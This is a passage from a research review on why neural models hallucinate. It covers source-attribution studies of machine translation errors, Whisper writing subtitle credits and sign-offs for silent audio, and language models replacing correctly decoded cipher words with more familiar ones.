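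In one pair, the English sentence says that Republicans Abroad are not holding a similar election. With a few letters missing from the English, the Chinese output said that administrators may keep or delete any comments under their control. This reads like a notice from a web forum, which is the kind of text the fallback explanation predicts.

The source contribution was about 0.1 higher in the hallucinations than in the good translations, on a scale from 0 to 1. The end token did not cause this difference, since it supplied 10.8% of the source's contribution in the hallucinations and 11.2% in the good translations.

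The results supported the other two hypotheses. In the hallucinations, fewer source tokens made a large contribution, and the beginning of the source contributed more than usual, even when the misspellings were elsewhere. The result about the number of tokens is somewhat less secure because Xu and colleagues chose the threshold for a large contribution that maximized the difference between the two groups.

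To measure the static pattern, they divided each output into short segments and averaged each source token's contribution within each segment. They then calculated the cosine similarity of neighbouring segments, which is 1 when two patterns have the same proportions. If three source tokens contribute 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 to one segment and 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 to the next, the similarity is 0.17/0.66, or about 0.26. One might expect a low value like this when a translator moves from one word to another.

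Hallucinations scored higher on this measure, by 3.2 standard deviations for repetitive outputs and 2.2 for fluent ones. The difference for fluent hallucinations is more informative, because we might expect repetitive output to have a repetitive pattern. When Xu and colleagues used attention weights instead of relevance, fluent hallucinations appeared less static than good translations.

The static pattern also occurred in hallucinations from undisturbed sources. Xu and colleagues trained a small classifier on disturbed sentences and tested it on 831 human-labelled translations of legal texts and TED talks. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random hallucination above a random translation that isn't one, was 91% for German–English and 97% for English–Chinese, where guessing would give 50%. Without the static measure, the AUC was 77% and 80%.

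However, the classifier used only how the source's contribution was distributed among its tokens, not the size of the source's share, so this experiment does not test the low source contribution hypothesis. The finding that this share rises therefore rests only on the disturbed sentences.

### Hallucinations with a low source contribution

Ferrando and colleagues used a different attribution method, ALTI+. It treats the output of each attention block as a sum of vectors, each derived from one token. The closer a token's vector is to the sum, the larger its contribution. ALTI+ then multiplies the contributions along each path through the network and adds up the results to get the share of each source and prefix token.

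They applied it to hallucinations they had caused by putting an unknown-word token into the prefix of a German–English translator. The source contribution dropped sharply, but they had tampered with the prefix, as Voita and colleagues had in their experiment.

Ferrando and colleagues also measured how much the source contributed to ordinary translations by an M2M model. It contributed much less when the model translated from English into Zulu and Xhosa than in the reverse direction. They suggest that a prefix in a language with little training data acts like a disturbed prefix. M2M models hallucinate more when translating out of English, but the researchers didn't check which of these translations were hallucinations.

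The best evidence for the low source contribution hypothesis comes from hallucinations that nobody induced. In *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022) applied ALTI+ to the 3,415 German–English translations that professional translators had checked for the paper *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*. They averaged the source contribution over all the words of each translation and treated a low average as a warning sign of hallucination. They compared this measure with an existing one, the probability the model assigned to its own output.

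| Detection of | Measure | AUC | Precision when catching 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully detached hallucinations | Probability of the output | 93.5% | 31.0% |
| Fully detached hallucinations | Source contribution | 98.7% | 67.4% |
| All hallucinations | Probability of the output | 83.0% | 13.9% |
| All hallucinations | Source contribution | 84.9% | 12.5% |

To catch 90% of the 118 fully detached hallucinations, a developer would have to flag about 340 translations using the output's probability, but only about 160 using the source contribution. Source contribution lost this advantage for hallucinations in general. Some partial hallucinations had low source contributions, like the fully detached ones, while others looked more like ordinary errors.

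Dale and colleagues also used source contribution to choose between alternative translations. They generated alternatives by randomly switching off parts of the network and kept the one with the highest source contribution. In a test on 200 sentences, this cut the hallucination rate by a factor of 2.5 to 3. But they compared it with the original translation, not with a randomly chosen alternative, so some of the improvement may have come just from translating the sentence again.

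*HalOmi* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023) was a larger test, covering 18 translation directions with a newer model, NLLB. On average, source contribution was no better than the output's probability at ranking translations by how badly they hallucinated. This doesn't overturn the earlier result, because the ranking included partial hallucinations, where source contribution had shown no advantage before. But the earlier result came from only one language pair, so it may not hold for others.

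### Possible reconciliations

The findings disagree partly because researchers produced the hallucinations in different ways. Voita and colleagues and Ferrando and colleagues altered the prefix and found that the source lost influence, whereas Xu and colleagues altered the source and found that it didn't. A mismatched prefix could lower the source contribution even if genuine hallucinations don't. But this difference in method can't explain Dale and colleagues' result, because they altered neither the prefix nor the source.

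The attribution methods also differ. Relevance propagation explains the score of one predicted token, while ALTI+ explains the decoder's last internal representation, regardless of which word it leads to. Dale and colleagues chose ALTI+ partly because it needed less computation. Running both methods on the 3,415 German–English translations and the 2,200 disturbed pairs would show how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of method.

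*Reducing Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation with Feature Attribution* (Tang, Fomicheva and Specia, 2022) adds to the doubt with a third method, integrated gradients, which measures how the output changes as the input moves gradually from an empty sentence to the real one. In a Romanian–English model, the source's contribution was more spread out in bad translations than in good ones (average entropy 3.91 against 3.51), whereas Xu and colleagues had found it more concentrated.

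Tang and colleagues identified hallucinations only by low quality ratings, so their sample probably included other errors. Still, when they trained the model to concentrate its source contributions, its BLEU score on the sentences it had translated worst rose from 10.7 to 24.5. They had no correct English translations, so they calculated BLEU by translating the output back into Romanian with Google Translate and comparing it with the source.

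Length may distort some comparisons. The source contribution falls as a translation gets longer, so an unusually long hallucination could have a low average even if the contribution at each step was normal for that position. Voita and colleagues avoided this by using sentences of equal length, and Xu and colleagues looked only at the first 15 output tokens, but Dale and colleagues averaged over whole translations.

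The type of hallucination also matters, because low source contribution identifies fully detached translations well but partial hallucinations poorly. However, the outputs that Xu and colleagues collected shared almost nothing with the good translations, so most were probably fully detached too. The type alone can't explain why these outputs had higher source contributions.

### Influence without information

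A source can affect what the decoder writes without conveying anything about the sentence's meaning. In an example from Tang and colleagues, a Romanian sentence describes villagers' customs around the trains that stopped at the local station of the C.F.R., the Romanian state railway. The English output was "Primary Copper Smelters - 40 C.F.R. Part 63, Subpart", followed by a string of Fs. In American legal texts, C.F.R. stands for the Code of Federal Regulations. The abbreviation came from the source, but the rest of the output is familiar legal text that has nothing to do with trains.

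In a similar example from Wang and Sennrich, a German line from the Koran tells the reader not to listen to those who deny the truth, and the medical model translated it as "Do not drive or use machines." The model kept the negative command from the source but completed it as a standard warning from a drug leaflet.

Attribution methods may count this kind of influence in the same way as the influence of a word's meaning, and may even count influence that has no effect on the choice of word. Suppose a decoder is choosing between "hotel" and "prison". The prefix gives "hotel" a score of 3 and "prison" a score of 1, and the source adds 4 to both. The source then contributes 4 of the 7 points for "hotel", or 57%. But softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so "hotel" has a probability of 88% with or without the source. The decoder is relying on its prior despite the source's 57%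 share.

Real networks are more complicated, but the example shows how the results of Xu and colleagues could be compatible with fallback. To translate a sentence, the decoder needs different information from the source as it moves from word to word. If the same few source tokens contribute in the same way throughout, the source works more like a fixed setting. It might make a certain topic or opening phrase more likely, while the decoder's learned patterns supply the rest.

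The source may then only determine which familiar text the decoder writes, as with the sentences about hotels invented for sources about travel. But the static pattern doesn't prove this, because a source contribution that stays the same could still strongly affect the choice of words.

Text that the decoder falls back on should be fairly probable, but the evidence for this is mixed. On legal texts, Xu and colleagues' German–English model assigned hallucinations a higher probability on average than other translations, and they noticed that a hallucination made up of common words could receive a high probability. In Dale and colleagues' data, by contrast, a low probability was a good sign that a translation was detached from its source. The two studies used different models and texts. Also, a decoder can assign its invented sentence a higher probability than any alternative even when that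 probability is low overall.

### Translation by large language models

Most of this evidence comes from encoder–decoder translators. Large language models usually have no separate encoder and receive the source as part of a prompt, which can also contain instructions and example translations. Text that doesn't come from the source can therefore come from elsewhere in the prompt as well as from the model's prior.

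*Analyzing Context Contributions in LLM-based Machine Translation* (Zaranis, Guerreiro and Martins, 2024) used a version of ALTI to compare Llama 2, a general language model, with Tower, which is Llama 2 trained further on translations and other text. Each prompt included five example translations. In one case, Tower copied the translation from the first example instead of translating the sentence it was given. That sentence contributed only about a quarter as much as the example's source sentence.

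Low source contribution identified Tower's fully detached hallucinations with an AUC of 97% from German to English and 89% from English to Russian. For Llama 2 from English to Russian, the AUC was 52%, hardly better than guessing. Zaranis and colleagues explain that Tower's hallucinations were usually copies of the examples in its prompt, while Llama 2's were not. The samples are very small, with 11 and 10 cases for Tower and 23 for Llama 2. But the results suggest that a low source contribution can mean that the model is copying from its prompt, in which case we can't predict its output from the training data.

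Some correct translations also began with a low source contribution, which rose as the translation continued. An average over the whole output would hide this change. It would also be a poor measure of what *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026) calls overgeneration, where a language model adds text that is not part of the translation, because the translated part could have a high source contribution and the added part a low one.

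Language models still produce hallucinated translations like those Google Translate became known for. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) examined their translations into English from languages with very little data. For Dinka and Kanuri, hallucinations were common, and in many cases every translation of a set of medical conversations was invented. Many hallucinations had religious themes, and a few were built around one key word from the source. In those few, the source seems to have influenced the output without providing much information, but the study was a preliminary reading of the outputs and didn't measure how much the source contributed.

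*Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests something similar about language models. It studies tokens that attract a lot of attention but carry little meaning. These tokens were most useful for detecting hallucinations when their vectors were also large, whereas the end token in translators has a vector close to zero. A large vector from a nearly meaningless token would strongly affect the model's internal state while adding little information about the input, and the paper describes the resulting states as dominated by the prior.

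### An experiment that could settle it

Attribution methods estimate where a prediction came from, but they don't show what would have happened with a different source. Researchers can test this directly by changing the source while holding the text already written fixed. The pairs that Xu and colleagues collected would be a good starting point, because each has an original source with a good translation and a disturbed source with a hallucination. Combining the two sources with the two prefixes gives four cases:

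| Text already written | With the original source | With the disturbed source |
|---|---|---|
| Beginning of the good translation | The model should continue correctly | If it starts inventing, the disturbed source is enough to cause the hallucination |
| Beginning of the hallucination | If it keeps inventing, the prefix is enough to sustain the hallucination | The model should continue the hallucination |

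Voita and colleagues' random prefixes approximate the bottom left case, but here the model would write the prefix itself. Repeating the test after one, two or more invented words would show when the prefix begins to influence the translation more than the source does.

The next step would be to measure how much the hallucination depends on its particular source. One could adapt Tiwari and colleagues' ratio by keeping the prefix fixed and dividing each invented word's probability with its own source by its average probability with other sources. A ratio near 1 would mean the word was about as probable with its own source as with others on average, as the simplest version of fallback predicts.

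If the ratio is much higher, two kinds of replacement source would show whether the hallucination depends on the source's meaning or only on particular words. The first keeps the meaning but changes the words that contribute most, for example by writing out the name of the Romanian railway in place of "C.F.R." The second keeps those words but changes everything else. If the hallucination disappears with the first replacement and survives the second, those words triggered it regardless of the sentence's meaning.

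Recent work has made comparable changes inside language models. *Translation Heads* (2026) found that adjusting about 1% of the attention heads linked to the target language, and 1% of those linked to meaning, made a model translate about as well as explicit instructions did. *Finding the Translation Switch* (2026) strengthened a single feature in a small Gemma model, which then translated sentences it had previously replied to or continued. These changes affect whether a model translates at all, so they can't replace the source swap. But a similar adjustment during a hallucination could test whether the model still has the source's meaning available and is failing to use it.

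The experiment should also include hallucinations from undisturbed sources, because the rise in source contribution has so far been found only in induced hallucinations. Dale and colleagues warn in *HalOmi* that findings about induced hallucinations may not carry over to natural ones.

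## What a speech recogniser writes when nobody speaks

Silence is a cleaner test of hallucination than the disturbed sentences used in translation experiments, because those sentences still contain words, some of which may rightly influence the output. When nobody speaks, the correct transcript is empty, so every word a speech recogniser writes is a hallucination. Researchers can therefore collect thousands of hallucinations without asking anyone to judge them.

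Most of this research concerns Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022 after training it on audio and captions from the web. Whisper processes 30 seconds of sound at a time. It is still widely used, and *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) reports that one version, large-v3, is downloaded about 4.6 million times a month.

A speech recogniser could produce text from silence in two ways. The decoder might have one general default, which it writes whenever the input is useless. Or it might have learned from its training data that certain captions accompany silence, so that silence prompts those words much as a recording of someone saying them would.

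### The same phrases again and again

*Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2025) tested Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 recordings without speech. The model wrote text for 40.3% of them. "Thank you" made up 24.8% of these hallucinations and "thanks for watching" another 10.3%. In all, 1,270 recurring outputs accounted for 67% of the hallucinations.

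Whisper could write different text when the researchers cut the same sound to another length, possibly because it pads shorter recordings with silence to 30 seconds, so the length of the sound changes how much silence follows it. In training, a long silence at the end presumably occurred mostly in the last piece of a video, where people also thank their viewers.

Other studies of large-v3 report very different rates, even for the same recordings. Three of them used UrbanSound8K, a collection of 8,732 short clips of city noises such as jackhammers and idling engines. Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025), in *Calm-Whisper*, counted any output as a hallucination and got a rate of 99.97%. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, discarded a transcript if Whisper assigned low probabilities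 both to speech being present and to the words it wrote, and got 95.98%. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, discarded a transcript if Whisper's probability of no speech was above 0.6, and got 76.08%. Zolkepli's results also depend on what counts as output, because large-v3 wrote words for 61.9% of 42 clips of faint room noise but at least a full stop for all of them.

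How often Whisper makes these errors also depends on the recordings. Zolkepli searched for clips in which Whisper either wrote words where a separate voice detector found no speech, or repeated itself at length. These made up 54.7% of the clips from AudioSet, a collection of YouTube sounds, but only 0.41% of those from GigaSpeech, which also draws on YouTube but trims its clips to the parts where people are speaking. A developer who tests only on trimmed speech would rarely see these errors.

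*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested Whisper on more than 13,000 clips of interviews from a research collection on aphasia, a language disorder, and found invented phrases or sentences in about 1% of the transcripts. It classed 38% of these inventions as harmful, for example because they added violence or implied a false authority. Whisper invented text more often for speakers with long pauses.

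### General default or learned caption

The two explanations predict different text. A general default should consist of words that are common in the captions as a whole. A learned pairing should produce words that are common in the captions of silent audio, however rare they are elsewhere. One can express the difference as a ratio:

ratio = p(text | silence) / p(text)

Here p(text) is the share of all captioned training segments whose caption is this text, and p(text | silence) is the same share among those in which nobody speaks.

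Suppose a German corpus has a million captioned segments, of which 1,000 are silent. "Vielen Dank" ("thank you very much") is the caption of 2,000 segments, 20 of them silent. A broadcaster's subtitle credit is the caption of only 200, but 150 of those are silent. The thanks are ten times as common as the credit in the whole corpus, but among silent segments the credit makes up 15% of captions and the thanks 2%. The credit is therefore 750 times as common among silent segments as in the whole corpus, and the thanks 10 times. Given silence, a decoder that fell back on overall frequency would be more likely to output the thanks, while one that had learned which captions go with silence would be more likely to output the credit.

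Whisper could plausibly have learned from its training data to pair audio without speech with text. OpenAI's paper on the model, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), reports that the training data included segments without speech, though at a reduced rate, to teach Whisper to detect speech. It also reports that an inspection of the data found many captions that covered only part of the speech or didn't line up with it. *Improving Large-Scale Weakly Supervised ASR by Filtering and Selection* (2026) reports that captions of this kind also contain text that nobody speaks, and that OpenAI trained on most of what it had collected after only minor filtering.

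The way Whisper marks silence may have made the problem worse. For a segment without speech, it learned to write a special no-speech marker where it would otherwise name the language. But when a program sets the language itself, the decoder writes a transcript anyway, and Whisper uses the marker's probability only to decide whether to discard that transcript. If OpenAI gave the marker to every silent segment without a caption, then the only silent segments Whisper learned to transcribe were those with captions, and the decoder was never trained to name a language and then write nothing.

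Vesterbacka, Rekathati and colleagues (2025), in *Swedish Whispers; Leveraging a Massive Speech Corpus for Swedish Speech Recognition*, mention a similar hypothesis, that Whisper was trained on too few silent examples with empty transcripts. They included 100 hours of such audio when training Swedish versions of Whisper at the National Library of Sweden. But they measured accuracy only on speech, so we can't tell from their results whether the silent audio helped.

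### Subtitle credits in the right language

The best evidence for a learned pairing comes from users who transcribed silence in languages other than English. Kieran Healy's blog post *The Sound of Silence* collects several examples from a GitHub discussion. In Arabic, one user always got a line that means "Translation by Nancy Qunqar". In German, another got a 2017 credit for subtitles by the broadcaster ZDF. A Romanian transcript ended with a request for viewers to like and subscribe. One participant suggested that subtitlers often put their copyright notice at the end of a video, over music, applause or silence, and that Whisper had learned to associate such notices with what is heard there.

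A general default can't easily explain these lines, because very few German speakers begin a sentence with "Untertitelung" ("subtitling"). Something in the silent input must make that first word more probable than the usual openings. Once the decoder has produced it, the rest of the credit may follow simply because those words usually come next.

The reports are anecdotes, and they don't all agree. Another user got "Vielen Dank" from silent German audio instead of the credit, and the discussion doesn't establish how often each line appears. Aparin and colleagues also suggest that Whisper learned from silent audio with unrelated captions, but they couldn't check this without the training data. Still, a particular translator's name or year is so rare in ordinary speech that the much more likely explanation for these cases is that Whisper learned to pair them with silence.

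### "So", "thank you" and a news broadcast

Generic words are harder to classify. In Wang and colleagues' test, the recogniser transcribed 55.2% of the city noises as the single word "so", and only 8.5% of the hallucinations were longer than five tokens. "So" and "the" are common in almost any English text, so a decoder could produce them without having learned anything about silence. "Thank you" is ambiguous because people say it often in everyday speech and also at the end of videos.

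A general default doesn't fully explain even "so". Many sentences begin with the word, but a decoder relying only on this default would continue the sentence. Whisper stopped after one word, which suggests that the audio still had some influence. It may have learned to do this from segments in which a speaker says "so" and then pauses, or from captions that start slightly too early. We can't tell which without the training data.

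Whisper also produces sign-offs in recordings that contain speech. The GDELT Project's *What OpenAI's Whisper Teaches Us* describes transcripts of a 2011 Ethiopian television news broadcast in Amharic. The first large version of Whisper filled much of the transcript between minutes 10 and 30 with English lines such as "please subscribe to my channel for more videos like this". Large-v3's output also included a line expressing hope that the audience had enjoyed the video. Zolkepli found that large-v3 can barely transcribe Amharic and makes more character errors than there are characters in the correct text.

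GDELT doesn't describe what was audible while Whisper wrote these lines. If people were speaking throughout those 20 minutes, silence can't be the only trigger for a sign-off. Speech that Whisper can't interpret may have the same effect, as the general-default explanation predicts. Whisper can also use the text from one 30-second window as context for the next, which could make it repeat a sign-off it has already written.

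Some invented transcripts are clearly related to the sound. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala report that a barking dog was transcribed as "dog, dog, dog, dog" and a car horn as "the train is coming up". These outputs are hallucinations because nobody said the words, but the decoder did use information from the input. Other examples in the same list have no obvious connection to the sound, such as a rooster transcribed as "i'm the best".

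### Taking the sound away

Researchers have also looked for Whisper's general default by withholding information from the decoder. *Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper* (2023) reports an experiment on Whisper tiny, the smallest version, in which the encoder received only padding and the experimenter chose the first word of the transcript. The decoder's most probable next words were those that commonly follow the chosen word. This is good evidence that the decoder can rely on general patterns of word order when it has no speech to transcribe, but it doesn't show which word the decoder would have started with.

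The same experimenter replaced part of the encoder's output for a real recording with its output for padding. In the original transcript, celebrities "answer hot questions while feeding even hotter wings". After the replacement, the sentence lacked the words "answer hot questions" but was otherwise unchanged. So silence in the middle of speech doesn't always make the recogniser invent text. The recogniser may have learned to associate sign-offs with the end of a video, which would explain this, but a single example can't establish it.

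*DecoderLens* (2023) deprived the decoder of information in another way, by giving it the output of an early encoder layer instead of the last one. With any of the first seven layers, Whisper medium wrote nothing when transcribing. Whisper small wrote single irrelevant words. Neither typically produced the sign-offs that users get from silence. Apparently, a lack of usable information is not enough to produce them, and the decoder may need the particular pattern that the encoder produces for a silent recording. However, the decoder never received this kind of signal in training, as with the zeros in Meng and colleagues' experiment.

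### Whisper's internal response to silence

Whisper can invent text for noise even when its internal state distinguishes that noise from speech. *Beyond Transcription* (Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 400 clips of speech and 400 of noise, concentrating on noises for which Whisper writes coherent words. A simple classifier trained on the decoder's internal state at each layer separated the two groups perfectly from layer 10 to layer 28 of 32.

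The speech and the noise came from different collections, so the classifier could have used differences in recording quality. Still, the result agrees with Borodin and colleagues' finding that the decoder's internal state reflects the absence of speech even when the decoder writes words. We would expect this if training had taught the decoder to write captions for silence, but also if it had never learned to use that information to output nothing.

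The decoder's design matters. Wang and colleagues ran the city noises through Conformer-CTC, a different type of recogniser that matches short stretches of sound to text without building each word on the ones before. It wrote text for 13.52% of the noises. When *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* masked 30% of the audio in speech recordings, a model without a language-modelling decoder mostly added garbled syllables, as in Sayed and colleagues' experiment.

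Wang and colleagues then looked for the parts of Whisper's decoder that caused the hallucinations. Each layer has 20 attention heads that process the text written so far. Disabling three of them in every layer reduced the hallucination rate on the city noises from 99.97% to 24.10%, but raised the word error rate on clear audiobook recordings from 2.12% to 3.57%. When the output is a single word such as "so", the only earlier text is a set of markers that specify the language and the task. These heads may therefore matter partly because they pass on the instruction to transcribe.

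The encoder's signal also affects whether the model hallucinates. Aparin and colleagues trained classifiers on encoder activity to predict which noises would cause a hallucination. The classifiers did clearly better than guessing, with an average AUC of 0.77 for large-v3 on a mixed test set. The researchers then adjusted a small number of features in the encoder's last layer. In Whisper small, this reduced the hallucination rate from 72.63% to 14.11%, with little damage to English transcription. But character errors on one Chinese test rose from 22% to 79%, so the adjustment probably affected more than the response to noise.

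Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala made a comparable change to the decoder. They compared its internal state on noises that made it write with its state on noises that it rejected, and removed the main differences whenever Whisper detected signs that nobody was speaking. The differences came from one collection of environmental sounds, but removing them also worked on the city noises, where large-v3's rate fell from 76.08% to 2.74%. This suggests that very different sounds put the decoder into a similar state. That would fit either explanation, because the state could be linked to particular captions or could simply leave the decoder to write what it usually writes. The change also made Whisper reject 2.86% of clear speech.

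### Deleting the phrases afterwards

Because the same hallucinations recur, a program can search transcripts for them. Barański and colleagues compiled a list of common ones. When they removed these from transcripts of speech combined with other sounds, the word error rate fell from 104.8% to 17.1%. The rate can exceed 100% because every invented word counts as an error, while the total number of errors is divided only by the number of words spoken.

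Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala had much less success with the same idea. Their list reduced the share of city noises that produced a transcript from 76.08% to 75.41%, and the share in their test set of environmental sounds from 44.25% to 38.75%. They built the list from 1,200 clips, so it probably missed many phrases. They also counted a clip as a hallucination if any text remained, whereas word error rate improves with each invented word removed.

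Zolkepli merged four public collections into a list of 40,891 phrases in 100 languages. Whisper's invented phrases vary more than the most frequent ones suggest. Of the 39,476 entries that Zolkepli considered for further use, about 35,600 had appeared only once, and many of these were long fragments. The other 3,882 had appeared at least twice, and half of them had no more than two words.

On recordings in which a voice detector found no speech, 53.6% of large-v3's outputs exactly matched a listed phrase, compared with roughly 18% to 22% on clips of speech from the same collection. People do say "thank you", so a program that deletes every listed phrase will also delete some real speech unless it first detects whether anyone was speaking.

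### Training Whisper to write nothing

Retraining can change how the model responds to noise. Wang and colleagues trained the whole decoder on 105 hours of noise and music with empty transcripts. It then wrote text for only 0.01% of the city noises, but its word error rate on speech was 100%. When they trained only the three heads they had identified, the hallucination rate fell to 15.51% and the word error rate on clear speech rose by less than 0.1 percentage points. They had chosen those heads using the same city noises they tested on, so the improvement may be smaller on other noises.

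Zolkepli suggested a different remedy, which was to also train the model on speech containing the phrases it tends to invent. Zolkepli used a speech generator to produce recordings of these phrases, such as "thank you for watching", and paired them with correct transcripts. Zolkepli then fine-tuned Whisper large-v3 in 33 configurations, once with these clips and once without. Without the clips, the training data was 77% silence, noise and music with empty transcripts, and the rest was speech.

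When retrained without the spoken phrases, 30 of the 33 models still wrote words for about 80% to 98% of a set of real recordings without speech. They also recognised between 54% and 60% of the phrases when someone really said them, down from 69.8% for the original model. Two other models wrote words for far fewer of the speechless recordings, but they missed even more of the phrases. Adding the spoken phrases to the training data reduced invented words in 31 of the 33 comparisons and improved recognition of the phrases in 32.

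The table gives the results for the configuration that Zolkepli considered best.

| Measure | Original Whisper | Retrained without spoken phrases | Retrained with spoken phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings without speech that got words | 99.9% | 15.0% | 47.8% |
| Spoken phrases recovered | 69.8% | 51.1% | 82.7% |
| Word errors on English audiobooks | 3.5% | 4.1% | 4.1% |
| Character errors, average of 58 languages | 30.5% | 68.0% | 39.8% |

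On the 42 clips of room noise, this model's hallucination rate fell from 61.9% to 2.4%, or from 26 clips to one. The improvement is less impressive on the larger set of recordings, and the original rate of 99.9% there is inflated, since Zolkepli had selected many of the recordings because large-v3 wrote words for them. This configuration is one of the two in which the model hallucinated less without the spoken phrases, so its advantage is that it combines fewer hallucinations with better recognition. It was probably also helped by the generated test phrases, which resembled the training clips.

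In the 33 comparisons, the models usually invented less after thousands of clips with these phrases were added to their training data. If Whisper simply wrote whatever was most common in its training text, they should have invented more, especially since each model trained on 16,000 clips and the additions reduced the number with empty transcripts from about 12,300 to 7,500. The models must have learned to use the sound to decide when the phrases were appropriate. But their extra training was designed to teach them this, so the result doesn't establish how the original Whisper acquired its phrases.

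### What the training captions would show

OpenAI hasn't published Whisper's training data. A researcher with access to it could use a voice detector to find the segments without speech and count their captions. If the German credit and the Arabic translator's name were common there and rare elsewhere, that would strongly support the idea that Whisper learned to associate them with silence. This idea would be hard to defend if silent segments had much the same captions as the rest. The count would also show whether "so" is often the only word in the caption of a nearly silent segment.

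*OLMoASR* (2025) describes a public substitute for Whisper's training data, a collection of 3 million hours of audio and transcripts from the internet, including 1 million hours selected for training speech recognisers. Researchers could compare what recognisers trained on this collection write for silence with the captions on its silent segments. The collection may differ from Whisper's data, but a close match would show that recognisers can learn what to write for silence from such captions.

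Frequencies alone can't prove the cause, so the next step would be to retrain. One model would learn from all the data, and a second from the same data without the captions on silent segments. The second would also get extra clips of people saying the sign-offs, to keep them equally common overall. If it still wrote "thanks for watching" during silence, the phrase would be part of its general default. If it wrote ordinary sentence openings instead, those would be its default, and the captions on silent segments would have caused the first model to write sign-offs in their place.

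Researchers could run one comparison without any training data, by giving the released Whisper silence, noise and clear speech in languages it can't transcribe, while keeping the language setting and recording length constant. If Whisper has a general default for audio it can't transcribe, it should produce similar text in all three cases. If it has learned to pair subtitle credits with silence specifically, it should produce them mainly when nobody speaks. The Ethiopian broadcast would be a good recording to start with, once someone had checked what is audible in its last 20 minutes.

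## When the input is clear and the familiar answer still wins

Models can give familiar answers even when the input leaves no doubt about the right one. A language model decoding a simple cipher may replace a rare word with a similar common one, and a model that answers questions about pictures may count two legs on a chicken that has three. A lack of information in the input can't explain these errors, though it can help explain why a speech recogniser writes words for a silent recording.

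### Weak evidence and a strong prior

For two possible answers, A and B, Bayes' rule takes the form of a sum:

log [p(A | x) / p(B | x)] = log [p(A) / p(B)] + log [p(x | A) / p(x | B)]

The first term on the right is the prior's preference for A over B, and the second is the strength of the evidence for A in the input x. If A is correct but B is more familiar, the first term is negative. B then wins if the evidence for A is too weak to offset the prior, or if the prior favors B so strongly that even good evidence isn't enough.

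A model can use only the evidence it extracts, which can be less than the input contains. Suppose a model has to decode a sentence that ends "a bridge of their owl", and "own" is 10,000 times as common as "owl" in that position. The words differ by one letter. If the model reads 99% of coded letters correctly and spreads its mistakes evenly over the other 25 letters, the code favours "owl" by 0.99 to 0.0004, or about 2,500 to 1. "Own" is still four times as probable. If the model reads 99.9% of letters correctly, the code favours "owl" by about 25,000 to 1, which makes "owl" 2.5 times as probable as "own".

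The answer depends only on the sum of the two terms, so researchers can't tell from a single wrong answer which term caused it. To find out, they have to change one term and leave the other alone, for example by making the familiar answer seem less relevant or by supplying the evidence in a form that is easier to use.

### Ciphers with unlikely answers

The early evidence comes from two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested them on tasks with exactly one right answer, where the prior should make no difference. One task was to decode rot-13, a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet. GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of ordinary news sentences, but only 13% of sentences made by replacing some words with unlikely ones and shuffling the result.

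Rare words could be harder to decode simply because the model has seen their coded forms less often. So McCoy and colleagues also changed one word in each ordinary sentence to a similar but implausible one, and predicted that the models would restore the original word. Both models did this more often than they gave the correct word. GPT-4 turned "owl" into "own", "otters" into "others", and the "beige" in "a very beige responsibility" into "big". This is better evidence for the prior than a drop in accuracy, because the researchers correctly predicted which wrong word the models would give.

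Encoding and decoding in rot-13 are the same operation, because moving a letter 13 places forward gives the same result as moving it 13 places back. Yet GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences correctly and encoded only 21%. Decoding produces probable English, whereas encoding produces strings like "Jryy, vg jnf".

The models also counted more accurately when the answer was a common number. In one example, GPT-4 counted 30 letters correctly but answered 30 again when there were 29. McCoy and colleagues used a billion words of C4, a public collection of web text, to estimate how common each number up to 100 is. GPT-4's accuracy at counting letters correlated more strongly with a number's frequency (0.88) than with its size (0.76). Accuracy was also higher for common numbers than for their immediate neighbours, which are just as hard to count to. C4 isn't OpenAI's training corpus, but the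 frequencies of small numbers are probably similar in any large collection of English.

Unfamiliar ciphers gave results more like the translators' inventions. When the cipher shifted letters by 10 places, which is rare online, GPT-4's answers often had little to do with the coded text. It decoded a sentence about a university professor as the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. On average, its answers were 68 single-letter edits away from the correct ones, compared with 3 for rot-13. This fits the sum above. A model that has barely learned a cipher gets almost no evidence from the coded text, so its answer depends almost entirely on the prior.

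But GPT-4 sometimes replaced the correct word with a less common one, as when it wrote "decryption" instead of "decision". McCoy and colleagues attribute this to the instructions, which mentioned ciphers and decoding. An unwanted word can therefore come from elsewhere in the prompt, as it did when a translation model copied its example translations.

Training a model to reason reduces the effect of the prior. A follow-up paper, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), tested a preview version of OpenAI's o1, which works through a problem before answering. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable. It also wrote more intermediate text when the answer was improbable, so an unfamiliar answer can take more work to reach even when the model gets it right.

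### From "infidel" to "infield"

GPT-4's final answers don't show whether it misread the letters or read them correctly and then wrote a more common word. Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues investigated this in *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution* (2025) using Llama 3 8B, whose internal states can be inspected. In one example, the model had to decode "jogjefm" by moving each letter back one place in the alphabet. It correctly listed the letters i, n, f, i, d, e and l, but then answered "infield" instead of "infidel".

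Misreading the code can't explain this error, because the model had already output the correct letters. Even after decoding every letter, the model can lose evidence when it combines the letters into tokens. Llama 3 normally starts "infidel" with the token "inf" rather than writing the word letter by letter. Here it began with the more common token "in" and continued with "field".

The model's counts showed a similar preference for common answers. Zhang and colleagues gave it sequences of 1 to 100 identical letters to count. It favoured multiples of ten and never answered with most of the other numbers, even though the test included every length equally often. At most of the less common lengths, it was never right.

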